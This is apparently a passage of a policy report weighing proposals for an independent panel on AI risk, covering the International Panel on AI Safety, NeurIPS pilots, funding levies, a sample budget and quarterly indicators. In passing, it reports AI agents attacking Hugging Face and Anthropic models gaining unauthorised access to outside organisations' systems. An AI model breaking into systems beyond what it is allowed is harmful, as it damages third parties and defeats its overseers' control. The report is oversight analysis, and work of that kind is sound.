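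*σ* / √(sum of (*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²).

Five annual results in a row give the slope a standard error of *σ*/√10, or about 0.32*σ*. Missing only the third year gives the same figure, because a result in the middle of the period doesn't affect the estimated slope. The standard error is larger if the panel closes after two years and a new group starts in the fourth year with a different test. If nobody knows how scores on the two tests correspond, analysts can compare only the first year with the second and the fourth with the fifth, and the standard error rises to *σ*, more than three times as large.

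For example, suppose capabilities double every 129 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, and each measurement is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The doubling time estimated from the unbroken series would usually fall between about 114 and 148 days. The estimate from the broken series would fall between about 92 and 217 days, a range too wide to show whether progress is speeding up. Keeping the same test therefore matters more than measuring every year, at least while growth is steady. If growth changes pace, the missing year might be the one that would have revealed the change.

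AI testing is unusually hard to resume after a gap. When a climate panel stops work, weather stations keep recording temperatures, so a later group can fill in the missing years. But an AI company may retire a model within a year or two, and outsiders may never get another chance to test an internal prototype. Tests also become too easy as models improve. In late 2025, METR wrote that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them, so it was building longer ones. To connect an old test with a new one, someone has to run both on the same models, and neither test can be too easy or too hard for those models. A group that returned after two years might find no available model that suited both.

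## Who could run an independent panel on AI risk, and on what terms?

A small panel with paid staff could add to the two official reports on AI by publishing frequent measurements, quick notes on incidents and a record of what companies refuse to show outsiders. It would still depend on those companies for most of its information. Researchers and AI executives have proposed several expert bodies since 2023, but most proposals do not settle who would choose the members or pay for the work.

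### The International Panel on AI Safety

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an International Panel on AI Safety. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) wanted computer scientists to run the panel instead of diplomats. It would gather other people's findings but would not do basic research or propose policies. They thought these limits would keep its costs low and help it avoid conflicts of interest. Companies would report to the panel voluntarily, and if a company refused full access, the panel would collect whatever was public.

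Eight days later, a group of seven published a list of design principles, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The group wanted the panel to have stable funding and complete independence in its analysis, but left the funding source and the form of governance for further discussion. Two of the seven, Suleyman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time. Under the heading "Impartial", the group wrote that the panel should protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information.

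Lewis (2023), in *AI hysteria is out of control*, objected that such a panel would move the debate into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies". Lewis described the panel as a regulator, which its proposers had ruled out, and thought AI was nowhere near acting in the world without supervision, a view that the attack on Hugging Face has made hard to defend. But the worry about executives helping to design the panel is reasonable. People who design their own assessor may leave out questions they would dislike, and the published principles contain no rule against companies nominating members or funding the panel.

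The executives' involvement also had an advantage because they could have opened their own companies to the panel. A professor with no ties to the industry can write stricter rules but has no company data to offer. A better arrangement would let companies advise on what information exists but keep them out of decisions about the panel's members, funding and questions. Executives' involvement was still a problem in July 2026, when Common Dreams reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening an AI for Good Global Commission with many technology executives on it.

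### A commission or two separate reports

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI. The commission would not be independent, but their doubts about it support the case for a panel that is. They expected governments to politicise its work and thought there was too little research for it to assess. The IPCC's latest assessment of the physical science drew on 14,000 papers, and climate scientists had an established discipline that could resist political pressure. Experts on AI risk had no comparable literature or discipline. Ho and colleagues suggested that the commission could hold workshops and publish research agendas to attract more scientists to the subject.

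They concluded that a commission seeking broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, and that fast progress might call for nimbler, less official advisory panels. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so people from the industry helped write this proposal too. They did not describe how a nimbler panel would work.

In 2024, after a workshop organised by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University, Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments deeply involved in the drafting, as at the IPCC. Another organisation would host a yearly report on advanced AI, with academics in control of the text and governments limited to something like endorsing the list of questions. The UN could formally request the yearly report as evidence for its own, but the two could be published on separate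 schedules.

Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for the yearly report. They defined robustness as a host's ability to keep working despite political or commercial disputes among its members or funders.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
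| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The ratings were explicitly only a starting point, and one is now out of date. The institutes were rated as robust because their network was small, friendly and technical. Since then, the American institute has changed its name twice and stopped publishing its research. The OECD has long experience of producing yearly technical reports, but it usually needs agreement from its 38 member governments, and China is not a member.

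The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, is the only one of the three that could host a panel free of government control. Its weakness is that its funding often comes one project at a time. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which the council's predecessor co-sponsored, had the same weakness. Pouget and colleagues also doubted that the council could deal with AI companies from as strong a position as a government body could.

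They had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments closely. The UN then set up something close to this. Independent scientists and other experts write its panel's reports, and governments do not approve the text. The yearly report continues under Yoshua Bengio, but it still has no permanent institution to host it.

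### A conference as the host

Bommasani proposed in 2025 that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should work out what the field agrees on. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so the conference could consult far more researchers than any panel. Bommasani rejected the international AI summits as too political and other research conferences as narrower or less prestigious.

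The proposal includes three inexpensive pilots. A standing working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite papers that survey scientists' views or work out why studies conflict. The organisers would also hold a debate on a disputed question and survey researchers before and after it to find out how much they agreed and whether the arguments changed any minds.

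Bommasani suggests starting with questions that depend on technical knowledge, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use tests that reflect the "state of the art", but scientists have not agreed on what that is. Another suggested question is whether laws should cover models according to the computing power used to train them. An executive order by President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but researchers disagree about whether such thresholds are a good guide to risk.

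These examples also show why the conference's ties to industry matter. If researchers voted on which tests count as state of the art, many of the voters would work for companies that had to pay for those tests. The organisers could report the results separately for company employees and everyone else, which would at least show whether the two groups disagreed. A NeurIPS working group would also have no special access to company records, so it could say which tests the field trusts but not whether a company had run them properly.

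Some researchers think the conference should stay out of policy, or that the field is too divided to agree on anything useful. Bommasani replies that people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on how to measure it. That seems right for tests and thresholds, but agreement on the chance of a catastrophe seems much less likely.

### Proposals made since the UN panel began

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, AI governance and risk modelling. Risk models estimate the likelihood and size of a harm by working through the steps that would lead to it. Participants wanted a trusted third party, outside government and industry, to help organisations share information. It might share general findings widely but give sensitive details, such as the steps of a possible attack,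 only to a few technical bodies.

They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The precedent is imperfect because NASA is a government agency. The system works partly because NASA does not regulate airlines, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional mistake. An independent AI panel could promise confidentiality, but it would need a government to promise not to punish a company for what it disclosed. Workshop participants also called for legal protection of this kind. The workshop's report does not settle who would run the third party or pay for it.

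The most detailed recent plan is for a body with a narrower job. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want AI companies to answer three questions in public: who inside the company can stop a system, who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A body of five to seven people would judge whether each answer contained a named person, a date, a number and a stopping mechanism that someone had used or tested, but it would not examine any models.

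Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. AI companies and investors who took part would pay a levy into a common fund, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of it. The body would update its judgements every six months, issue emergency statements after incidents, and dissolve after two years if no company or fund had joined. Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose that three of the four work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

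The levy is the weakest part. Five AI companies could supply all the money without any of them exceeding the 20% limit, and they would have a common interest in lenient judgements. A company could also stop taking part if it disliked the body's conclusions.

| Proposal | Who chooses members | Who pays | Access to companies | Speed | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI Safety | Not settled | Not settled | Voluntary reports | "Regularly" | Governments and the public |
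| Commission on Frontier AI | Probably governments | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Governments |
| Yearly report beside the UN's | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Intermediaries who collect and anonymise data | At least yearly | Governments, partly through the UN |
| NeurIPS pilots | The conference | The conference | None beyond what attendees know | Yearly, with work in between | Researchers, then policymakers |
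| Workshop's third party | Not settled | Not settled | Confidential reports | Whenever the evidence changes | Companies and technical bodies |
| Body to judge companies' answers | Not settled for the first members | Companies and investors | Published answers | Every six months, and after incidents | The public and investors |

### The case against another panel

A new panel could easily repeat existing work. Bengio's team and the UN panel both publish yearly and can issue shorter papers in between, and METR assesses companies directly. Each new body also needs reviewers and asks the same few company employees for the same information. Pouget and colleagues reply that no single organisation can be fast, technically deep and open to every country, so several should divide the work. According to UN India's *AI explained*, the UN panel found that stronger independent evaluation was necessary.

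These replies justify a panel that does something different, but not one that writes a third summary of the literature. Bommasani warns that although parallel work is usually harmless in science, several groups that each claim to speak for the field can make a consensus harder to reach. A new panel would therefore do better to measure things than to announce what scientists agree on.

A new panel might also end up with the same people, in which case it would add little independent judgement. Bengio already helps to lead both official reports, and he helped write a strategy for Europe published in September 2026 and the 2023 proposal for a commission. Robert Trager of Oxford helped write that 2023 proposal, the two-report plan of 2024 and a 2025 design for the UN panel. None of this is improper, since they are experts in a small field.

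An independent panel could exclude anyone serving on an official panel and recruit accident investigators, auditors and security specialists. It would lose some expertise, because people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare, according to Jackson and colleagues' workshop. Strict rules on outside ties would shrink the pool further. Morse and colleagues wanted the UN's main expert committee to have no direct ties to industry or government. According to Minkara, the UN chose members from both, and Ahmed reported that by September it had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

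A private panel would also have little standing outside rich countries. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with Russia, China and European countries in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. No government would have voted for a panel set up by a few universities. Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) contrasts the UN panel with a G7 summit where leaders and technology executives talked while the rest of the world watched. Many governments would see a panel of American and British professors as more like the summit than the UN panel.

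Appointing members from more countries would help an independent panel, but it would not give the panel a mandate. The panel could instead supply evidence to bodies that have one. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University suggested in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that outside observatories could track a fixed set of measures across many countries for the UN panel to use. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the UN used without any formal arrangement. But the British government had commissioned the review, which gave it more standing than a university group's work would have.

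The panel also could not compel a company to disclose anything. This is a reason to expect less from any panel and to give regulators legal powers, but it is little reason to prefer the two official reports, which are also produced without the power to compel disclosure.

The complaint that unelected experts would set the agenda is harder to answer, because even choices that look neutral have political effects. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, which makes harm look like nobody's decision. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the panel emphasised catastrophic risk, as some of its prominent members do in their own research, and didn't explain how it had ranked its topics.

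An independent panel would make similar choices with even less of a mandate. Governments could ignore its advice, as they often do. But if it counted security breaches and not job losses, breaches would probably get more attention. If the panel invited the public to suggest what to measure and explained its choices, those choices would be easier to challenge but no more democratic.

### One design in detail

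Suppose a university hosts a panel of nine part-time members, supported by ten full-time staff. A committee from several countries' scientific societies chooses the first nine, and at least four come from outside the rich countries where most AI researchers work. Members serve staggered three-year terms. None may work for an AI company, own shares in one or sit on an official AI panel.

If ten staff cost $250,000 each a year, the panel members cost $400,000 in total, and legal advice, travel and software cost $600,000, the annual budget is $3.5 million. If each donor can give at most 20% of that, or $700,000, the panel needs at least five donors, none of which can be an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly require two years of funding before their body publishes anything, which here would mean raising $7 million.

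Pooling money from several donors makes it much less likely that the panel will close suddenly. If a single donor had an 80% chance of renewing, the panel would have a 20% chance of losing all its money. With five equal donors who each had an 80% chance of renewing and decided independently, that chance would fall to about 0.03%. But the chance of losing two or more donors would still be 26%, and losing two would remove $1.4 million, the pay of five or six staff. The panel would be less secure than these figures suggest if donors all lost interest in AI at the same time.

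The staff update five indicators every quarter.

| Indicator | Main source | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI agents can complete, with a list of leading models that no outsider has tested | Published tests | Tests may contain too few long tasks |
| Days that outside assessors had with a model before the company released it | Assessors and companies | Long access can still be shallow |
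| Requests for access that companies granted, narrowed or refused | Assessors' records | An assessor can inflate refusals by asking for too much |
| Days from the first sign of an incident to its recognition, and from then to disclosure | Incident reports | Nobody can count incidents that nobody has recognised |
| Share of assessors' recommendations that companies carried out | Companies' replies | Companies may carry out only the easy ones |

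If the newest evidence is a month old on publication day, the evidence lag averages 2.5 months and peaks at four. At METR's estimated doubling time of 129 days, the length of task that AI can handle grows by a factor of about 1.5 over the average lag and 1.9 over the maximum, compared with 3.7 and 10 for the yearly schedule considered earlier. But the staff can only report tests that somebody has run, so during METR's gap in mid-2026 they would have had nothing new to report for the first indicator except the number of models missing.

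The incident times would be more informative. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of the UN panel's brief, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If other companies took as long to recognise a warning, regulators would know that requiring faster disclosure would not be enough on its own.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a risk model should be updated when important new evidence appears, not just on a schedule. The panel therefore also publishes a short note within ten days after a company discloses a serious incident. The note separates what the company has said from what outsiders have confirmed, lists the missing records and gives a date for the next version.

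If a panel had published such a note on the attack on Hugging Face ten days after OpenAI's admission, the note would have come out before members of the House of Representatives called for an investigation, and more than seven weeks before the UN panel's brief. This first note would probably have understated the attack, because OpenAI's first disclosures did, but legislators could still have learned from it which logs to ask for.

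Members do not have to agree on every conclusion. Each one publishes a separate estimate for a set of questions that events will settle within a year, such as whether another company will disclose that its agents broke into an outside system. A simple score for each answer is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the member's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A member who says 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens, while one who says 1% scores 0.98. If it does not happen, they score 0.09 and 0.0001. One event proves little, but after several dozen questions readers could see whose estimates deserved more weight. The scores would say less about catastrophes, because nobody can check a forecasting method against disasters that have not occurred.

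The panel would publish its access agreement with each company, including which records its staff can see, what the company can redact and how long it can delay publication. If a company withdrew, the panel would announce it. Some companies would refuse these terms. METR offered companies the option to withdraw without an announcement, partly to keep good relations with those it assessed. A panel that insisted on these terms might start with only two participants.

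Having so few companies would also limit what the panel could publish. A company may be willing to report its number of security incidents if the panel releases only an industry total. But if only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn its rival's. The panel would need at least three companies to keep each one's figure hidden from the others, and more would be safer.

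### What the panel could report, and what it could not know

This panel could advise governments to adopt or drop a particular safeguard, which neither official report is allowed to do. It could study military AI, which the UN panel's mandate excludes. It could also use confidential records, which Bengio's rules have no procedure for, and tell readers how much of the evidence it had to leave out. The official panels could in principle compare companies by name, but a body that doesn't depend on government support would find it easier. It would have to accept that companies that ranked poorly might stop cooperating.

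The panel would know little about models at companies that refused it access, and nothing about the results of the US government's classified tests. It would also miss whatever the companies had missed. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside count published before that search would have left out all four, and would then have risen because Anthropic had looked harder, even if its models were behaving no worse.
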